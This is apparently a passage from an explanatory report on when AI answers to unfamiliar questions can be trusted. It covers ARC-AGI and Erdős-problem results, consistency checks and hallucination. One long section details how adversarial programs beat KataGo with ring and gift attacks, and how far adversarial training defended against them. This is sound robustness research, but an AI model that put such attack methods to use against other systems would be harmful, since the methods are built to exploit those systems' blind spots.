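The ARC-AGI tests require very little knowledge but present an unfamiliar problem each time. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to another grid. For each puzzle, at least two people with no special training could solve it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model had scored 37.6 per cent. The winner of its 2025 competition, which had a much smaller budget per puzzle, scored 24 per cent. A year later the winning score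 was 91.25 per cent, according to a short news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. Scores were still below 1 per cent in May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why two leading models failed.

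In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 per cent with one *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9 per cent with another. With the first, the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The second, the Provider Adapter harness, also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the history when it grew long. OpenAI designed these features for the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with an earlier model.

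The games were equally unfamiliar under both harnesses, so unfamiliarity can't explain the 37-point gap. The gap seems to come mostly from what the model could remember. Reasoning effort also mattered, and when ARC Prize set it to low, the model scored 17.5 per cent with the Standard harness and 98 per cent with the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that the higher score depended on software that rival developers cannot use. This matters for ranking companies, and ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for like-for-like comparisons. But the 99.9 per cent score is still valid evidence that the model can handle something new, while the lower score is a valid measure of how it performs without the adapter's features.

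With the adapter and its highest effort setting, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. With the Standard harness, it kept notes on objects, controls and plans in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize calls the results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. The games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most situations in which people want advice.

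### Mathematics that nobody had solved

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by specialists. The current version has 43 problems, only two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98 per cent. The problems are new to the model if its developers kept them out of training, but the specialists who wrote them already know the answers.

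A more demanding test uses problems that nobody has solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and 652 of them were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 that he thought important and difficult. He and Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI turned these into a test, which they describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. A system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, so that a program can check the proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

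Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the results of five models on this test. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, Astra solved 5, though some of its attempts on 3 of those 5 failed. In the main test, every failed attempt ran out of time or money before producing a valid proof.

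These scores are low partly because the test requires proofs in Lean, so a model could find the idea for a proof and still fail. An AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known result missing from Lean's library.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions found with or without AI, but OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month settled many of the problems at once. A quarter of these hard open problems were solved in about two months, which would be difficult to explain if AI systems could only repeat what people had already written. But we can't infer from the count how likely a system is to solve the next problem on the list, because companies have disclosed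 little about how they got their most impressive results, including how many attempts failed.

### What counts as outside the training distribution

Sun and colleagues knew exactly what they had deleted from FourCastNet's training data, so it was fairly clear which storms were out-of-distribution. They still had to decide what made a storm new. A record low pressure for the western Pacific may not be new to a model trained on similar Atlantic storms, and a low pressure that is common in the middle latitudes can be new in the tropics. They suggest judging novelty by whether storms anywhere in the data behave the same way.

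It is much harder to tell whether a question is new to a general language model. Developers train these models on a large part of the world's writing and then on many reasoning tasks, and outsiders usually can't inspect either collection. If "new" means only that the exact question never appeared in training, many everyday requests are new, and models answer them well. A stricter definition would require that nothing similar appeared, but then someone has to decide what counts as similar. For example, a puzzle with new colours may use a familiar rule, and an unsolved problem in mathematics may be solvable by a known method that nobody had thought to apply to it.

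The disagreement over ARC-AGI is largely about whether AI systems can handle problems their training didn't cover. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that the reasoning of frontier models is limited by the knowledge in their training, and that this leads to new forms of contamination, in which a test score reflects preparation more than general ability. Training on thousands of puzzles in the same style as the test could be enough to cause this, even without the answers, and some of the ARC-AGI-3 games are public. On this view, high scores show that developers have extended training to more kinds of problem. Others would say that a system which works out the rules of a private game in fewer moves than most people is generalising in every sense that matters.

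Both descriptions could be true, since people also solve new problems with methods they learned on old ones. But if a question counts as in-distribution whenever the model answers it correctly and out-of-distribution whenever it doesn't, then "models fail out of distribution" is true by definition and predicts nothing. The claim is useful only if researchers can classify a question before they know whether the model got it right.

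### How to tell for a given question

Dates can sometimes show that an answer was absent from a model's training data. Epoch AI compares the date of each Erdős solution with the date when a model's training data end. As of 29 October, the training data of every model it had tested ended in June or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems, so none of these models could have learned a solution in training. When later models are trained on the published solutions, Epoch can drop those problems and compare models on the rest. However, the dates don't show whether the method behind an answer was also new.

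Researchers can also delete one kind of example from the training data and retrain the model, as Sun and colleagues did. This gives the clearest answer, but each of their 25 small models took about a week to train on four powerful processors, and the largest language models require vastly more computing. Searching the training data for close matches takes less computing, but outsiders can do it only if the developer shares the data. Masters and colleagues used a published measure of similarity to training examples to help choose MEK1, and the models still failed on it in the same way.

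One way to test an AI's answer, without access to its training data, is to change the question so that the answer should change too. Suppose someone asks an AI whether a bridge design can carry a given load, and it says yes. They could then ask about the same bridge with half its supports removed. If the answer is still yes, the first answer probably didn't depend on the supports. This can expose a bad answer, but passing the test doesn't prove that the original answer was right. The test also requires the user to know how the answer should change, which becomes harder as questions move beyond human knowledge.

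### What a user can infer about a new question

The evidence of failure and the evidence of success are not directly comparable. The clearest failures come from specialised models, including FourCastNet, an early weather model, and the successes come from the most advanced general models of late 2026. Newer systems may be less prone to such failures, but they also had advantages in these tests that FourCastNet lacked. A model playing ARC-AGI-3 sees what each action does and can correct a wrong guess, and a model working in Lean can try again when the checker rejects a proof. FourCastNet had to forecast five days of weather from a starting state, without any new observations.

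AI systems can sometimes answer questions whose answers were absent from their training. The Erdős proofs are strong evidence of this, and a model's forecasts of strong storms in an ocean where its training data had none are weaker evidence. But a system that does very well on familiar cases can still fail on unfamiliar ones, as FourCastNet did on strong storms despite normal scores on everything else.

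Knowing that a question is new gives very little guidance about whether a system will answer it correctly. In September 2026 one model scored 99.9 per cent on unfamiliar games, 98 per cent on private mathematics problems, and 3 per cent on unsolved ones. Someone with a new question would need to know which of these it most resembled, and might not be able to tell from the system's answer. A better guide is the system's record on earlier questions that were new in the same way and whose answers somebody could later check. The successes in games and mathematics are a good reason to give such a system hard unsolved problems, especially where people can detect a wrong answer, but they don't justify accepting its answer to a new question just because the system gave it.

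## Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple strategies

FourCastNet failed on strong storms because researchers had deleted them from its training data. The best programs for the board game Go have a similar blind spot that nobody created on purpose, even though they trained on tens of millions of games.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

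### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, released by David Wu in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began to attack it. Given a position, its neural network estimates the chance of winning and assigns a probability to each possible next move. KataGo then searches a tree of possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones to follow and how good they are. Each step of this search is a *visit*, so more visits mean more looking ahead. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo can weigh 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

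KataGo learns by *self-play*, playing both sides of each game. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the moves that its search ranked highest, and its estimates of who will win towards the actual results.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional and is superhuman beyond 128 visits a move. At 512 visits, its estimated rating was over 600 points above the top human player's, which under the usual rating formula means it would win about 97 per cent of games against that player.

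A more recent match supports this ranking. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage worth about 18 points. Before the match he said it was "currently impossible" to beat AI on even terms, according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

### One game from set-up to capture

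Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. Like any player, it could only place stones or pass. *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, goes through one of the adversary's games, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move.

The adversary opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was over 90 per cent. A strong human would also have had a large advantage from that position. At move 20 the adversary began a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead, meaning KataGo could capture it whenever necessary. Elsewhere the adversary played mostly near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

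At move 74 the adversary started to use the dead stones. KataGo had begun to surround them, and over the next hundred or so moves its surrounding stones joined into a closed ring. Meanwhile the adversary slowly built a wall around that ring.

Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found one of the saving moves. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that nothing could save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

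In another game, in which KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, its estimates of its chance of winning gave little warning before the adversary captured the ring on move 273. The estimate was 91 per cent at move 248 and below 1 per cent at KataGo's next turn. It was above 99 per cent again at move 254, below 1 per cent at move 266, 99 per cent at move 268 and below 1 per cent at move 272.

Most games had fewer swings. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

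### Beating KataGo without playing well

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary by having it play over a million games against fixed copies of KataGo. It started from random play and faced weak early versions first, then stronger ones with more search. It could also use KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply.

This training first exposed a weakness in how KataGo passed. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would pass while some of its territory still contained enemy stones, so it lost that territory under the scoring rules for computer Go. In a sample of 250 games against the adversary that exploited this, KataGo won only 3, though its final estimate of its chance of winning was above 99.5 per cent in every game. The team added a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass and repeated the training, and the new adversary found the ring strategy.

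Its results against KataGo without the passing rule were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Extra search helps somewhat. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had played a losing move after about 1,600 visits. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

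The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and earned a novice's ranking. So KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and novices beat the adversary. A single scale of strength can't represent these results, because on such a scale a player who beats a stronger opponent should also beat weaker ones. The argument from superiority depends on a similar assumption, that a high rating is evidence about every position.

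Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People did much better once they understood the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest program available on the same server. According to *Human games*, he captured the ring even in the game he lost, but had given up too many points elsewhere. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a top professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more programs.

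Wu has suggested an explanation. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to count the group's liberties, and it may do this by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information could keep circulating, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and treat the group as very safe. Large rings are rare in normal play, so this way of counting would nearly always work in training.

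Wang and colleagues found some support for this by changing single stones. In one position from a real game, swapping the colour of one stone broke the ring but changed the score by at most a point and left the best moves the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. This links the error to the ring but doesn't show that repeated counting causes it.

### Three attempts at a defence

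In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08 per cent of its self-play games started from hand-picked positions with rings. Within months the original adversary was losing almost every game. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated networks, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this up by testing three defences.

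KataGo's developers kept adding hand-made ring positions to its training, including some from the new attacks. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made larger, longer rings. It won 56 per cent of games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Training it took 9 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

They also found a "gift attack", which doesn't use rings. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to take one back. But taking it back would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and capturing the two stones brings a dead group of the adversary's back to life. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained under that rule and its network received a list of the moves the rule forbade. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did much worse against deeper search. According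 to *Positional adversarial training*, Pelrine copied it against KataGo at a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat every adversary it had trained against, but the next adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Another, which started from an early version of the original adversary, won 81 per cent at 512 visits with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, though only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. The defence training also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since the 2022 network it started from won 66 per cent of games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits.

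KataGo and the other programs that lost to ring attacks use, or probably use, convolutional networks, which process a board by combining information from neighbouring points. That might explain why they misjudge large rings. So the team trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals, but at 65,536 visits it lost 78 per cent of games to an adversary with extra training against it. That adversary's total training took over four times as much computing as the new program's. However, the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, also won 2.5 per cent of games against the new program at 512 visits.

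All three defences made attacks harder, and defending against one fixed attack took few resources. But none reliably stopped attacks that used a slightly different ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against.

### Self-play against an equal

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks as the sole cause and now mainly suspect self-play. KataGo trains mostly against equally strong copies of itself, which evaluate the board the same way. If one copy wrongly treats a ring as safe, the other probably does too and won't try to capture it. The ring then survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the mistaken estimate. KataGo would learn more about this weakness from a much weaker player who tried to capture rings than from a perfectly matched opponent.

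This is a plausible account, but the evidence for it is mostly that another explanation failed. The team also leaves open the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning more generally. The repeated-defence experiment gives some support to this view. The defender played 18 per cent of its games in each round against an adversary, and still learned to handle only particular rings rather than rings in general. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, as might methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues recommend these but did not test them.

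*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tried a network that combines both designs. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable. The newest KataGo network in their own tests dates from May 2024, so it is uncertain whether the networks of 2026 have the same weakness. Shin's victory doesn't settle this, because he had a head start and, according to the Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), played the final game cautiously and concentrated on territory.

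### Positions that arise only when someone looks for them

One objection is that these games involve sabotage and have little to do with ordinary use. Many professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring. Someone who asks KataGo about a normal game will almost certainly get excellent advice.

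The objection is right that KataGo's 97 per cent loss rate against the adversary doesn't show how often it is wrong elsewhere. But three years of heavy public use had not revealed that KataGo could miss something a novice could see, so a long record of success is weaker evidence about rare questions than it might appear. People could also produce these positions easily once they knew about them.

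Go programs also make errors when no one is trying to exploit them. They have trouble with certain very complicated openings, and KataGo's developers dealt with one, the "flying dagger", by adding many examples of it to the training. The transformer program was trained without such examples. *Vision transformer* reports that the program lost to the professional Ryan Li after falling behind in that opening, then won a rematch in which he agreed to avoid it.

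Chess engines can also misjudge a *fortress*, a position in which one side has far fewer pieces but the other side can't break through. Experts can often recognise the draw, while an engine may keep reporting a winning advantage. Fortresses occur in ordinary games. Engines can also give contradictory evaluations of equivalent positions.

A search for good answers can also find an AI's errors, as an attacker would, without anyone intending it. Suppose an engineer has an AI score a million bridge designs and picks the one with the highest score. If the AI greatly overrates even a few odd designs, the engineer may well pick one of them.

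### Whether KataGo is superhuman

These results led to a dispute over whether the programs should be called superhuman. A LessWrong essay, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, argues that they probably should not, because strong human players can beat the strongest programs. KataGo's results against professionals, including those who started with extra stones, support the other side. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat KataGo* reports that the program had never lost to a professional with a two-stone start before July 2026, though the earlier matches were unofficial.

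Much of the disagreement goes away once the measure of skill is stated. KataGo is superhuman at winning ordinary games against people, but not at avoiding blunders in every position. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, *human robustness*. A program is human-robust if an all-knowing observer could not consistently get a substantially better result by handing some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. None of the Go programs they tested met this standard, since an amateur could defend against the attacks virtually every time.

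Human robustness is closer than a high rating to what people would want from an oracle, but a human-robust program could still be wrong wherever people are. The standard also depends on an observer who knows when to hand over, which real users don't have. Since 2022, Go players have had a partial substitute, but only because someone found the ring problem. They can check large rings themselves and otherwise follow the program.

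## Different answers to the same question

Rotating a chess position by 90 degrees doesn't change which side is winning, as long as there are no pawns and castling is impossible. So if an engine gives White a good chance before the rotation and a poor one after it, at least one of the two evaluations is wrong. Anyone who knows the rules can see this, even if they can't tell which side is ahead.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general way of testing systems whose answers people can't verify. A *consistency check* starts from a rule about how the true answers to related questions must fit together. The tester asks the questions and looks for answers that break the rule. For example, no team can win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so the chance that Argentina survives the group stage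 must be at least as high as the chance that Argentina wins. If a model puts the chance of winning at 50 per cent and the chance of surviving the group stage at 40 per cent, at least one of these figures must be wrong, even though nobody knows the right figures before the tournament.

Anyone who uses the model as an oracle, accepting every answer because the model gave it, will accept both figures even though they conflict.

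Contradictory answers put a lower limit on the number of errors, though they don't show which answers are wrong. If a machine answers the same yes-or-no question ten times, with seven yeses and three noes, at least three of the answers are wrong, so the machine is not an oracle. If it answers yes all ten times, either all the answers are right or all are wrong, and we can't find out which by repeating the question. The five copies of FourCastNet that all forecast a weaker Hurricane Lee would have passed a consistency check of this kind, so passing one doesn't show that a system is an oracle.

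### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues ran most of their chess tests on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than people. Leela rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (that player will win). They made four kinds of change that should leave the rating almost the same, and counted how often it moved by more than a given amount:

| Change | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
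|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's set-ups | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but some of them matter. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent. After the move was played, the estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to checkmate.

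The 20.2 per cent figure is weak evidence about ordinary chess, because the boards without pawns were random arrangements that rarely come up in serious games. The positions for the other three checks came from a database of games. But random sampling also misses many failures. A genetic algorithm that kept altering positions to make the contradictions worse found up to nine times as many.

More search made Leela more consistent, but only slowly. Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, and the trend was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, cutting the failures a hundredfold would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

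The other two tests used language models. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast sporting records in successive years, and some of the forecasts had a record getting worse from one year to the next, which can't happen unless officials annul a record. In the bail test, GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes denied a defendant bail but granted it when the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The rule that an extra felony shouldn't help a defendant get bail is a matter of justice rather than logic, so a critic could dispute it, but a judge probably wouldn't.

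Some of the same researchers returned to forecasting with newer models. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a contradiction by how much money a bettor could be certain of making from it. If the model used its Argentina forecasts as prices for tickets that pay £1 if the event happens, a bettor could sell it a ticket on Argentina winning for 50p and buy one on Argentina surviving the group stage for 40p, ending up 10p ahead. If Argentina wins, the two £1 payments cancel out. If Argentina goes out in the group stage, neither ticket pays. If Argentina survives the group stage but doesn't win, the bettor collects another £1. The bettor makes at least 10p whatever happens, so the prices must be wrong. Paleka and colleagues also found that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate, so consistency is some evidence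 of accuracy, though far from proof.

### Sixteen attempts at an easy question

GPT-4 is several generations old, and Google DeepMind researchers have since tested much newer models on questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 544 elementary prompts, some with pictures. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

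The test has 136 families of four closely related prompts, and each model gets four attempts at each prompt. On the main measure, a model passes a family only if it is right on all 16 attempts. The top five of the 18 models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, and all five scored 100 per cent when one success in repeated tries was enough. On the main measure, those five scored between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent, and one of the weaker models scored 18.6 per cent.

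A small chance of error on each attempt becomes a much larger chance of at least one error over 16 attempts. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 16 right is 0.99^16, or about 85 per cent. With 98 per cent accuracy the chance falls to about 72 per cent, and with 96 per cent accuracy to about 52 per cent.

The top five models had strict scores of 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. If their errors were independent, accuracy of 96 to 98 per cent would give strict scores of only 52 to 72 per cent, so the errors must be concentrated in a few families. The best model failed about ten of the 136 families. If it was wrong on 2 per cent of its 2,176 attempts, it made about 44 errors, or more than four in each of those families. So in a typical failed family it could answer the questions correctly, but did so only about three times in four.

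Bunched errors leave a user better off on most questions and worse off on a few. They also invalidate the common shortcut of multiplying AI agents' separate chances of failure to estimate the reliability of the group. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Two agents that each fail one time in 100 would both fail one time in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but one time in 100 if they always failed together.

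The wrong answers seem to cluster mostly in vision, which accounted for 73 per cent of them. Extra reasoning before answering helped far less with vision than with text and symbols.

These scores don't measure the error rate on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had trouble with. They built each family of questions from a seed question, which qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The seed question also had to be simple and relatable, and it had to be shocking to see a leading model fail it. The exam is good evidence that systems that do advanced mathematics can fail easy questions, but it doesn't show how often a user will see such a failure.

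### The same 22 questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They used questions that the public might ask, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored the answers by hand on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and balance.

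The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and on the more sensitive subjects none of them repeated the central piece of misinformation. But they sometimes presented old figures as current, or a rule from one UK nation as if it applied to all four. In a few cases the answers were plainly inconsistent.

The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and describes some of their errors. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. The women's team won the European Championship in 2025. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

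One of Gemini's errors came when it was asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It apparently took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August.

Different answers to a question asked weeks apart prove an error only if the facts stayed the same in between. If a chatbot names one prime minister in June and another in August, both answers may be right. The system may also have changed. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability applies to one exact set-up, and that any change to the model, its instructions or its tools requires repeating the affected tests. Ten weeks of good answers may therefore be evidence about a version of the chatbot that its maker has since replaced.

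### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Asking again can expose the football error, because the answer varies. It does much less to expose an outdated benefit rate that a chatbot gives every time. Statisticians separate these two kinds of error when answers are numbers. *Bias* is the distance between the average answer and the truth, and *variance* is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. For squared errors the two parts add up exactly:

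average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets. One program guesses 88, 90 and 92 on three attempts. Its average is 90, so its squared bias is 100, and its variance is only about 2.7. Another program guesses 85, 100 and 115. Its average is right, so it has no bias, but its variance is 150. The second program has a larger squared error on average, but its user can see that the guesses disagree and can average them to get a better answer. The first program's user sees three similar guesses and has no reason to suspect they are wrong.

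Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how models fail. They call the share of error that comes from variance *incoherence*. It would be under 3 per cent for the first program above and 100 per cent for the second. They found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but not in all.

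This share can rise even when total error falls. If improving a program cuts its squared bias from 100 to 10 and its variance from 20 to 10, its total error falls from 120 to 20, but its incoherence rises from 17 to 50 per cent. Still, the finding about long tasks is bad for anyone who wants one dependable answer to a hard question, because hard questions need long reasoning.

### Half the time, or four times in five

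METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, also relates success to the length of a task. It times how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent, and its *80 per cent horizon* is the length at which that chance is 80 per cent.

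*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts the 50 per cent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, at about an hour, but its 80 per cent horizon at only about 15 minutes.

A simple model shows why the gap should be large. Suppose every minute of a task carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake, and the chance of avoiding one for 60 minutes is one half. The chance of avoiding one for *t* minutes is then one half raised to the power *t*/60. That chance is 80 per cent at about 19 minutes, not far from the measured 15, and 99 per cent at about 52 seconds. Real tasks don't have a constant risk per minute, and METR's curve has a different shape, so the last figure is only an illustration. But it shows that a person can infer little from a headline figure of "one hour" about which tasks they could hand over without checking the result.

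### Whether reliability is rising

Rabanser and colleagues, who found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability, divide reliability into four dimensions:

- *Consistency* covers whether an agent succeeds or fails on the same tasks each time, whether it takes similar steps, and whether its costs stay similar.
- *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy survives a change in conditions, such as a tool that times out, a date in another format, or a request in different words. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent keeps three quarters of it and scores 0.75.
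- *Predictability* is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- *Safety* combines how often it breaks a rule with how much harm follows. If it does so in 10 per cent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, it scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues single out consistency and predictability as the areas most in need of research.

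Reliability lagged behind accuracy partly because the definitions deliberately separate the two. The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, and so does one that always succeeds. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it nine times in ten sees its score fall from 1 to 0.64, though any user would prefer the newer version. The measure is suited to predicting what an agent will do, but for someone who wants right answers, a better measure is how often an agent is right on every attempt, which Kelly and colleagues use.

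By measures of that sort, reliability has been rising quickly. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, roughly as fast as the 50 per cent horizon. When a leading model's 50 per cent horizon is four times its 80 per cent horizon, the 80 per cent horizon needs two doublings to reach the current 50 per cent one. If the trend holds, tasks that the model completes half the time are ones its successors should complete four times in five about 14 months later.

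Google also says that leading models made "significant progress" on Humanity's First Exam over six months, but gives no figures. Some of that progress could be luck. Suppose the five models used to select questions each had a 5 per cent chance of getting a particular question wrong on any attempt. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one error, enough to meet that requirement, would be 64 per cent. When tested again, the same models would be right 95 per cent of the time without having improved. Google is also inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, to keep the exam up to date, so scores may fall without any model getting worse.

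## Why wrong answers are given with confidence

Repeating a question can expose a guess, because the guess tends to change. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. Anyone who asked only once would have seen a single exact date, with no sign that it was a guess.

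Researchers call a plausible false statement from a language model a *hallucination*. They would do much less harm if a system's confidence fell whenever it was likely to be wrong, because people could then ignore the doubtful answers. Several separate causes prevent this.

### Confidence far from the training data

The oldest of these results concerns *classifiers*, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A classifier computes a score for each class, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that in one very common type of network, the probabilities almost always concentrate on one class when an input resembles nothing in the training data.

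These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so each class score is a set of flat pieces joined at the edges. There are finitely many pieces, so an input that keeps moving away from the data eventually stays on one of them. From there, the gap between the top score and the others usually grows in proportion to the distance, and the top probability approaches 100 per cent.

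Suppose a program tells ducks from geese by weight alone. With two classes, the probability of "goose" is 1/(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the goose score minus the duck score. Suppose training has made the gap equal to 2 × (weight in kilograms − 2). A 3.3-kilogram goose then gets a gap of 2.6 and a probability of 93 per cent. A 10-kilogram swan gets a gap of 16, so the program calls it a goose with over 99.9999 per cent confidence, even though the swan is less like the birds in the training data.

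Several remedies exist for this fault. Hein and colleagues added training that enforces low confidence far from the data, and it worked surprisingly well on images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the others as inputs move far from the training data.

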